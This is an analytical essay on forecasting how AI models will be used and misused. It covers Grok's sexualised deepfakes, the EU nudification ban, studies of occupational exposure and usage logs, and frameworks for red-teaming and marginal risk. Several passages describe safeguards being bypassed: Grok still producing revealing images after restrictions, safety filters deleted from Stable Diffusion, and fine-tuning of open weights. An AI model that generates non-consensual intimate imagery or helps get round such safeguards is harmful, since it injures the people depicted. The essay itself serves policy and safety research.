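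The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks of their services every year. The information needed for a warning about Grok was available, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item".

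In mid-January X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restriction did not cover its separate app and website. IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that Grok was still hosting such images months later.

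### A ban based on foreseeable use

EU legislators responded by making the prediction of use from design part of the law. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The press often calls it a ban on "nudification" apps, but it reaches further than apps made for the purpose. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

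- the company intends the system to generate such material
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, whether the outcome is foreseeable depends on the system's design, training, architecture or functions. A regulator can check whether the outcome is reproducible by making the same request many times. To decide whether it is foreseeable, the regulator also has to consider what people are likely to want. The regulator doesn't have to estimate how many people will do it, so this forecast is much easier than the ones OpenAI's staff bet on.

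The regulation leaves companies free to develop the underlying ability. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority as saying that the ban concerns a system's intended purpose and use, "not the technology itself". For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it appears not to cover pictures of women in bikinis, which Grok made in great numbers.

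Open models are harder to fit into this scheme, because their developers can't correct a copy that someone has already downloaded. The regulation's corrective measures take into account how a company releases its system. Under the regulation, safeguards should also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of AI, had argued that open-source developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The regulation's effect on open models may depend largely on whether regulators count 15 minutes of LoRA training as a significant modification.

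Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, however, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Their operators built these sites for a single use, so no one needs to predict how they will be used, but authorities still have to find the operators and stop them.

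### How people modify released weights

Hawkins and colleagues searched for something specific, but other researchers have studied model repositories more broadly to learn what generally happens to weights after release.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links each fine-tuned model to the model it came from, forming family trees. Models in the same family resembled each other, so a parent model indicates something about its descendants. But descendants also drifted in consistent directions. Multilingual models tended to have English-only descendants. Model documentation became shorter, and more of its text came from templates or automatic tools. Licences moved from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or "copyleft" ones, which allow changes if people share the result on the same conditions. The original developer's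 terms are therefore an unreliable guide to the terms on later versions.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on the same site. Another 16% went to models with continued pretraining, in which a developer extends the original, broad training. Quantised models, which store each weight less precisely so that they fit on smaller machines, accounted for 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice, and a test of the original model would not reflect those changes.

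Licences appear to be moving the other way in this study, where fully open licences lost downloads to licences with acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses. Both findings can be true because *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* follows licences from parent model to descendant, and a model family can have thousands of loosely licensed descendants that hardly anyone downloads. A few popular originals with use policies would then dominate the download figures.

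These studies reveal much more about how people modify models than about why. Researchers rely mostly on what uploaders choose to disclose, which is often little. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that almost 30% of models on the site had no tags at all. Even a tag such as "text generation" wouldn't distinguish a model used for advertising from one used for fraud. Deepfake models are unusually easy to count because their makers tend to name them after the victim, but Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders conceal a sexual purpose to avoid breaking a site's rules.

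### What design settles and what it leaves open

A simple formula shows which part of a forecast can come from design. Let N be the number of requests that people make to a system, s the share that ask for a harmful output, and c the share of those harmful requests that the system fulfils. The number of harmful outputs is then

H = N · s · c

With a closed model, a tester can estimate c before release, and the developer can lower it later. With an open model, c depends largely on whoever downloads the weights, since they can remove the filters and fine-tune the model to add a face that the original couldn't produce. In both cases, N and s depend on the users.

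A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, 1% of them for sexual deepfakes. If its limits let through only 1% of those, it produces 1,000 deepfakes, compared with 100,000 if it has no limits. If a celebrity's joke makes such requests popular and their share rises to 40%, the service produces 40,000 deepfakes with limits and 4 million without. In reality, the share of requests for deepfakes and the share fulfilled also influence each other, since people ask more often when they see that a request works.

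Knowing c therefore better supports a forecast that a use will stay rare than one that it will become common. If a closed system reliably refuses harmful requests, it produces few harmful outputs relative to demand, but if it complies, the number could be almost anything. The marginal risk of those outputs requires a separate assessment.

Design also affects who can check the forecast. The company that runs a closed model can keep records of requests, and in Grok's case outsiders could count the images because the account posted them publicly. Nobody has comparable records of how people use Stable Diffusion on their own computers. A forecaster in 2022 could have predicted from its design that people would make deepfakes with it and that no one would be able to stop them all. But the design gave no reason to expect that about 7% of its more popular variants would be made for deepfakes, rather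 than 1% or 50%.

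## Do forecasts from capability match what people use language models for?

Ordinary use of language models offers the largest test of whether capability predicts use, because it leaves far more records than misuse does. People drafting an email or planning dinner have little reason to hide it. In 2023 researchers rated thousands of work tasks by whether a language model could speed them up, and AI companies have since published summaries of what people ask their models to do. Some of these summaries sort conversations into the same list of tasks, so researchers can compare the ratings with recorded use task by task.

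### How to score a job

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took their tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks within them. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

- E1: the model alone, used through a chat window, would halve the time
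- E2: the model alone would not, but extra software built on it could
- E0: neither would

In the β score, an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. The lower score for E2 allows for the cost of developing the extra software. O*NET marks some of an occupation's tasks as core and others as supplemental, and core tasks get double weight:

β = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of task i, and wᵢ is its weight, which is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one. The table shows the calculation for an invented bookshop assistant with four tasks.

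| Task | Type | Label | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | Core | E1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Check stock and reorder titles | Core | E2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Shelve books | Core | E0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Write the monthly newsletter | Supplemental | E1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The last column adds up to 4 and the weights to 7, so β is 4/7, or 0.57. Without credit for the reordering software it would be 0.43, and with full credit 0.71. The amount of credit matters much more in the real data. According to the human raters, 3% of American workers have over half their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% do if E2 tasks count in full. With β, about 19% do.

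The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often had to judge jobs they had never done. Barbers were scored as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues attributed to ignoring how important each task is to the job. They did not forecast when or how widely people would adopt the technology, although they expected adoption to come first where it saved the most time. β is therefore a forecast of what the models can do, and reading it as a forecast of use assumes that use will follow ability.

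### Feasible tasks and observed tasks

In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic tested that assumption with a measure they called observed exposure. They started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, and counted a task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. They gave full weight to tasks that people handed over entirely and half weight to tasks that people did together with Claude. They then scored each occupation by weighting its tasks by the share of working time each one takes.

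Suppose the bookshop assistant spends 30% of the day on emails, 20% on reordering, 40% on shelving and 10% on the newsletter. In Claude's logs, people get help with such emails and hand over such newsletters, but nobody uses Claude to reorder books. Observed exposure is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. With the same time weights, β is 0.5, so observed exposure is half of what the ratings would suggest.

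The real gap was often wider. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could theoretically speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33% of it. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure because their tasks rarely appeared in the logs.

Part of this gap comes from how Massenkoff and McCrory measured it. A programmer who used Claude as an assistant on every task would reach only 50%, and work that people do with ChatGPT or another company's model doesn't count. The 33% is therefore lower than the share of computing tasks that people do with AI.

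A fairer check on the ratings is the share of observed use that fell on tasks rated E1 or E2, which was about 97%. Tasks rated E1 alone made up 68% of use. If people had used Claude evenly across the whole database, these shares would have been about 50% and 15%, matching the proportions of tasks that raters had given those ratings.

The ratings were therefore very good at identifying tasks people would not use Claude for, though some of these, such as pruning trees, were obvious. They were much worse at identifying which feasible tasks people would use it for. For example, raters gave "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" the maximum score of 1, and Massenkoff and McCrory agreed that a language model could speed it up, but they did not see anyone use Claude for it.

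### What people ask ChatGPT for

O*NET covers only paid work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of use of ChatGPT's consumer plans, which had 700 million weekly users by July 2025. The team, from OpenAI and two universities, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic and by whether they seemed related to paid work, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read them. The team checked the model's classifications against human ones on a public set of chatbot conversations. The sample excluded business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

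The share of messages related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. The number of these messages more than tripled, but the number of other messages grew eightfold. The table shows each main topic's share of all messages.

| Topic | July 2024 | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
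| Technical help, such as programming and calculation | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Writing made up 40% of work-related messages, more than any other use. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text they had supplied. Over the whole period, requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10% of messages and computer programming 4.2%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, and games and role play for 0.4%.

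Someone who knew only the models' benchmark scores could have predicted some of this. Models that pass exams are likely to be useful for tutoring and for looking things up. But they would probably have expected more programming and mathematics. Developers test both heavily, yet together they made up about 7% of messages. Benchmarks with known answers would also have given little reason to expect so much editing, because there is no single correct way to improve an email. Eloundou and colleagues did better, finding that jobs which rely on writing or programming were especially exposed, and writing did become the main use at work. But no one could have predicted from their ratings that nearly three-quarters of messages would have nothing to do with work.

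Programming also shows how much the answer depends on the product. Chatterji and colleagues compare their 4.2% with an earlier Anthropic study, in which coding made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The two percentages have different bases, but even among work-related ChatGPT messages, all technical help made up only just over 10%. Chatterji and colleagues think the two services attract different users. They also suggest that technical help's share of ChatGPT use fell because programmers moved to other tools that use OpenAI's models, such as its coding agent Codex. If so, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that people would program with these models but been wrong about which products they would use.

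Some changes in use did follow a new ability. The share of messages about images and other media jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT better image generation, and it stayed higher after the first excitement passed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a further rise to 7.8% after the company released another image model in April 2026, but guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the three largest uses. These figures probably miss a lot of professional use. OpenAI warns that the data in its *Signals individual data* (2026), which run to September 2026, underrepresent business and technical uses because they leave out Codex and company accounts.

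Forecasting from anecdotes can overstate how often people use chatbots for personal conversations. A 2025 analysis by Marc Zao-Sanders of posts on Reddit, Quora and other sites ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think his sample was unrepresentative, and people may well be more likely to post about an emotional conversation with a chatbot than about a corrected cover letter. Still, at the volume of June 2025, the 1.9% of messages that are personal conversations comes to about 50 million a day.

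The clearest evidence that use depends on more than ability is that people use the same model differently at different times. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on 16 April they dropped sharply. Claude was no better at tax law on 14 April than on 16 April, so any test of the model would have given the same result on both days.

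### How well the ratings predict who uses AI

The ratings look more useful for predicting which workers will use AI than for predicting what they will use it for. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) compares several exposure scores with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks a representative sample of American workers whether they use generative AI at work. The survey had enough answers for 141 occupations, in which adoption ranged from 5% to 87%. The table gives each score's correlation with adoption, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

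| Exposure score | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, counting E2 tasks in full | 0.73 |
| An earlier score based on AI benchmarks, by Felten and colleagues | 0.70 |
| Dominski and colleagues, for AI before chatbots | −0.01 |
| Dominski and colleagues, for chatbots | 0.40 |
| Dominski and colleagues, for AI agents | 0.57 |
| Dominski and colleagues, for the increase from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |

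A correlation of 0.73 means that the 2023 ratings account for a little over half of the variation in adoption between occupations. This is a success for forecasting from capability, because the survey took place between August 2025 and May 2026, more than two years after the ratings. The 0.77 may be partly due to chance, because Dominski and colleagues tried several versions of their score on the same survey and this was the best result.

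Some of the forecasts' success probably comes from the difference between desk jobs and manual ones. On Dominski and colleagues' exposure score, 11% of workers in the least exposed quarter of occupations have a bachelor's degree, compared with 63% in the most exposed quarter. Predicting language model use from each occupation's share of graduates alone might have worked fairly well too.

Forecasts for individual occupations could still be far off. Computer programmers and web developers had similar increases in exposure, but 81% of programmers used AI and only 43% of web developers did. Some of this gap may be noise, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and an adoption rate from so few people could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The survey question also covered any use of generative AI at work, so a web developer who wrote one email with ChatGPT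 and a programmer who delegated whole projects would both have answered yes.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for evidence of more serious use in about 888,000 "skill" files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each file contains instructions that somebody took the trouble to write to teach an AI agent a particular job. They measured how closely the skills' descriptions resembled the tasks in O*NET, then averaged the results for each occupation. This index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a rating of what AI could technically be trained to do, 0.47 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and only 0.26 with Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure.

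Lee and colleagues conclude that capability predicts delegation to agents better than it predicts chat use. They argue that people can easily try a chatbot on anything, but build an agent only where they expect it to work. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The index measures whether skills and tasks have similar descriptions, not how often anyone runs the skills, and the skills mostly come from technically skilled early adopters. About half of all occupations also had an observed exposure at or near zero, which left little variation for the index to correlate with.

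### Problems with the logs and the ratings

So far we have treated usage logs as the record against which to judge the ratings. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that a company's logs reveal as much about its customers as about the jobs that people do. They measure the distortion with a ratio:

ψ = (occupation's share of the platform's conversations) / (occupation's share of employment)

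If the platform's users were typical of the workforce, ψ would be 1 for every occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer apps, so their ψ is about 9. In traffic from software that businesses connect to Claude, their share is 52% and ψ is about 15. Food preparation workers, with 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, have a ψ of about 0.08.

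Results from usage data also vary with time and product. Between the first release of Anthropic's usage data, in December 2024, and the fifth, in February 2026, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Most moved only to a neighbouring quarter, and the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.85. Yin and Ogut attribute the shifts mainly to changes in who used Claude, for example after Anthropic launched Claude Code. When they estimated how exposure had affected employment since 2022, they found a decline using data from the consumer apps and an increase too small to distinguish from zero using data from the business channel.

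When Yin and Ogut adjusted the exposure scores to match the actual workforce, the most exposed occupations changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The adjustment gives more weight to occupations that employ many people, so it is more useful for estimating how many workers AI might affect than for predicting how it might affect a particular cashier.

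Classifying conversations by task introduces a separate error. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers have jobs that include it. Presumably many of these conversations came from people in other jobs, such as nurses or salespeople, who wanted help with a document. When Bick and colleagues asked workers directly, the most popular 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in the chat data. People seem to use AI for a wider range of work than one would infer from the chat data.

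None of the log-based scores that Yin and Ogut examined correlated above 0.41 with the AI use that workers reported in the survey Dominski and colleagues also used. The two studies calculated their correlations differently, so the 0.41 isn't strictly comparable with the 0.73 for Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. But it is quite possible that expert guesses from 2023 are a better guide to who uses AI at work than one company's records of actual use.

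The ratings are also a problem, because human raters and GPT-4 agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the model alone would halve the time a task takes. They agreed on 81% of tasks, but would have agreed on about 75% by chance, since each put only about 15% of tasks in the group where it would. The correlation between their answers was 0.22.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that ratings by AI models can also be unstable. They asked models to rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, then changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. More than 20% of the ratings changed. When the models first read relevant news articles and research abstracts, less than 1.6% changed.

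The better-informed ratings were also lower in many industries, and closer to observed use of Claude. Mouchel and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual ratings are too high, which would mean that part of the gap between feasible and observed use was never real. They may be right, but being close to current use is weak evidence that a rating of ability is accurate. If people are slow to adopt AI, an accurate rating should be well above current use. The news articles also reported where companies had already deployed AI, so the models were partly rating adoption.

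Unstable labels affect scores for whole occupations less, because errors on individual tasks tend to cancel out. When Dominski and colleagues had models from three companies rate every occupation, the models' scores correlated above 0.9 with each other, but the level of exposure varied much more between models. Such ratings are therefore more reliable for ranking jobs than for claims such as "94% of this work is feasible".

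### Will the gap close?

Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed use to grow until it covers what is feasible. They list several reasons why it hasn't yet: limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for special software, and the time people spend checking results. If these obstacles are temporary, a forecast based on capability correctly predicts what people will use the models for, but predicts it too early.

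Good evidence suggests that people take time to discover what a model can do for them. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by when they signed up and found that every group sent more messages per person over time. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to people slowly finding new uses for abilities the models already had. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task types is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people also get better results from Claude the longer they use it, though those who got poor results may have stopped using it.

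In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic asked what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure for their occupation and lower than the theoretical exposure. Nearly six in ten expected the share to rise within a year. The respondents were regular users, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, so other workers might well give lower figures.

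The set of feasible tasks has also grown since 2023. By Dominski and colleagues' ratings, the share of tasks with an exposure of at least 50 out of 100 rose from 8% with the first chatbots to 41% with AI agents. Use could therefore increase every year without narrowing the gap, so a persistent gap doesn't prove that people have rejected the technology.

Other evidence suggests that part of the gap will last. On ChatGPT, the share of work-related messages fell even among people who had joined early. That share should have risen with experience if people were gradually using the model for more of the work tasks it can do. Instead, they turned more to personal uses as they got used to the product, and ratings of occupations don't cover those uses.

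Highly paid experts may also choose not to automate their work for reasons other than AI's ability. In occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, Lee and colleagues found more agent skills where pay was higher. In those that require at least a master's degree, they found fewer where pay was higher, even when they compared occupations where AI tools were rated equally able to help. They suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, which would mean that the ratings overstate what AI can do in these jobs. Alternatively, they suggest that professionals may have enough control over their work to decide for themselves when to automate it, which would mean that the ratings are correct and these professionals don't want to hand the work over.

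In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues looked at where human raters and GPT-4 disagreed, and found some tasks where capability and use are likely to differ. Some, such as meetings and negotiations, would require several people to change their habits, which does happen but usually takes time. Others, including counselling, involve rules or expectations that a human should exercise judgement or empathy, and these could last indefinitely. In a third group, such as making reservations, other software already did the job, so a capable language model may add nothing.

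To tell slow adoption from lasting indifference, researchers would have to track a fixed set of tasks that models could already do in 2023, and record whether workers have suitable software and permission to use it. They would need to survey a representative sample of workers, because a rise in use in one company's logs may only mean that it has gained different customers. Even several years of low use wouldn't prove lasting indifference, because a convenient product can reveal demand that nobody had noticed, as Claude Code and ChatGPT's chat window did. But if doctors' offices had a reliable tool for authorising drug refills, were legally free to use it and still did the job by hand, they would be unlikely to start using it because of a higher test score.

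## If a model can help with a harm, will someone use it for that?

In ordinary work, people leave many of a model's abilities unused, partly because organisations are slow to change. Criminals may be quicker to use them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't need to wait for an organisation to adopt a new technology. Even very rare misuse can matter. If one person in a million misuses a service with a billion users, that is a thousand people.

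Developers therefore can't take much comfort from the gap between what models can do and what most people do with them. But researchers disagree about how much a test of the model alone reveals about misuse.

### An email that could be phishing

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues against relying on such tests. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, but an honest colleague could send exactly the same words. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore keep a model from writing any phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

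Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with biological weapons and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about growing cells and handling materials, as any biologist might. A propagandist could ask for an accurate news summary and add misleading context afterwards, so the model wouldn't need to write anything false. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

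They conclude that red-teaming can't settle whether people could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would instead use it to learn how much attackers could achieve with the best current models, so that defenders have time to prepare. They would also rather have outsiders do it, because a company that builds the best hacking system it can around its own model may discover a misuse it can't prevent, which gives it a reason not to look.

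Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They had also included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether the person in the picture agreed. A developer can still block all nude images, which they consider a reasonable tradeoff, but blocking all emails would be a far greater loss to users.

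In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) had already given examples of the promise and limits of working on the model. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image model DALL-E 2, which should make the model worse at producing them. But DALL-E 2's content filter blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and users of early versions of Stable Diffusion could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

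Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider red-teaming useless, and O'Keefe agrees that some defences belong outside the model. They mainly disagree about where to put defences, which is a separate question from what a test can predict. A tester who sees a model write a persuasive email can correctly predict that criminals could use it for phishing, even if no developer could train the model to recognise when they do.

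Some of the missing context could come from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or institutional affiliation, which are harder to fake than a story in a prompt. A service could then answer a verified virologist's question and refuse the same question from an unverified user. These checks wouldn't help much with phishing, because verified office workers routinely ask for emails similar to the ones used in attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor see more promise in reviewing accounts afterwards, when an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together and perhaps at the attack itself. Both methods require a company that controls access to the model.

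### The same advice for different people

Context also matters when the user means no harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with advice on health and personal finance. They wrote 48 questions based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as low income, heavy debt, chronic illness and isolation.

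Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for clients with high vulnerability.

Real users might have told the model more about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score that the judge gave without seeing the client's profile. Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference. The two lists shared about four of their top five facts.

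These scores are only weak evidence of actual harm. Nobody followed the advice, and the researchers did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. The judge is a language model, and it may mark down almost any advice when it reads that the client is poor, ill and lonely. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a single safety score can describe the risk to everyone who receives the same answer.

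### What a model can't do

The case for testing the model is strongest for the worst harms. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) covers events that might kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including hacking, deception, manipulation and acquiring weapons. It proposes a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities are enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

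This rule assumes misuse instead of predicting it. That is sensible when a single case would be a catastrophe, because a developer can't wait to see whether it happens. The rule is less useful for phishing, which happens every day, because the developer needs to know how much more of it the model causes. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that people may trust test results too much, and that the amount of harm depends on the world outside the model. They note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

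Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use capability tests to argue that a model is safe. They call this an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, and which abilities the model would need.
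2. The developer sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make the harm significantly easier than existing tools do.
3. Testers give the model proxy tasks that stand in for the real one. For example, they can't have an amateur build a biological weapon, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.
4. If the model does badly despite serious efforts to elicit its abilities, the developer concludes that nobody can misuse it for that harm.

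People can't misuse a model for something it can't help with, but it is difficult to establish that a model can't help with a particular harm. The developer may have overlooked another route to the harm, as with the imaginary terrorists who used a model for logistics when testers had worried about chemistry. Shah and colleagues admit that a threshold such as "meaningfully" helping an amateur is hard to turn into a test. They also leave open how much effort testers should put into elicitation, since testers can always improve a model's performance a little further.

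The inability argument also stops working once a model has the ability. Language models now write phishing emails well, so a developer can no longer argue that they can't. The developer has to show instead that safeguards are good enough, and here Shah and colleagues partly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, as a property of the system itself, but they say that assessing misuse requires looking at the broader context in which people use the model.

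### An example with invented numbers

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain. Someone who intends harm needs help from AI and usually other things as well, such as the ingredients for a toxin or social media accounts that look authentic. The misuse then has to reach its victims. A simple product shows how a model's ability fits into such a chain:

expected harms = I · s · h · d

All the values in this table are invented.

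| Factor | Meaning | Value | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who intend the harm | 2,000 | Police and intelligence work, past cases |
| s | Share of them who choose this model | 0.05 | Usage logs, investigations |
| h | Chance that the model gives them usable help | 0.4 | Tests of the model and its safeguards |
| d | Chance that the help makes the difference between success and failure | 0.1 | Uplift studies, past cases |

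The expected number of harms is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4. If a better model doubles h to 0.8, the number rises to 8. If the model stays the same but a convenient free app raises s to 0.5, it rises to 40. A base-level evaluation would detect the first change but not the second, because it measures only h. An uplift study can help estimate d, but neither kind of test measures I or s. Outside evidence about those two is also thin. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors actually use AI.

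A reliable zero is more informative than a high score, as with the share of harmful requests that a system fulfils. If h is 0, the result is 0 whatever the other numbers are. If h is 1, the result is 10 with the other values in the table, but could be anything from 0 to 2,000 depending on s and d.

It takes a lot of testing to establish a zero. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get help from the model and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be about 1% per attempt. Someone who makes 50 attempts and can recognise a useful answer would then have a chance of

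1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4

of getting one. That is the value of h in the table, so even 300 failures in a row are compatible with four expected harms.

As with the deepfakes, the factors influence each other, so a rise in h may raise s and even I. The formula also gives all harms the same weight. Four fraudulent emails may hardly matter, but an expected 0.01 mass killings could be far too many. So it can be reasonable to assume misuse when the harm is extreme, as Shevlane and colleagues do, without believing that it is likely.

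### Compared with what?

The value of d depends on what people would do without the model. In the example, raising s from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the number of harms tenfold. But if all the newcomers had switched from another model that helped them just as well, society would be no worse off, so the relevant measure is marginal risk.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of models with openly available weights. The table shows how the paper applied them to two kinds of misuse.

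| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-sponsored groups, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
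| 3. Describe existing defences | Several layers of security, software patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | Vast numbers of images; non-experts can use models fine-tuned to depict a specific person |
| 5. Consider new defences | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Some models run on a phone, so nobody can withdraw them; action against specialised models and the spread of images is possible |
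| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and the balance won't shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models already released, even if new ones have good safeguards |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

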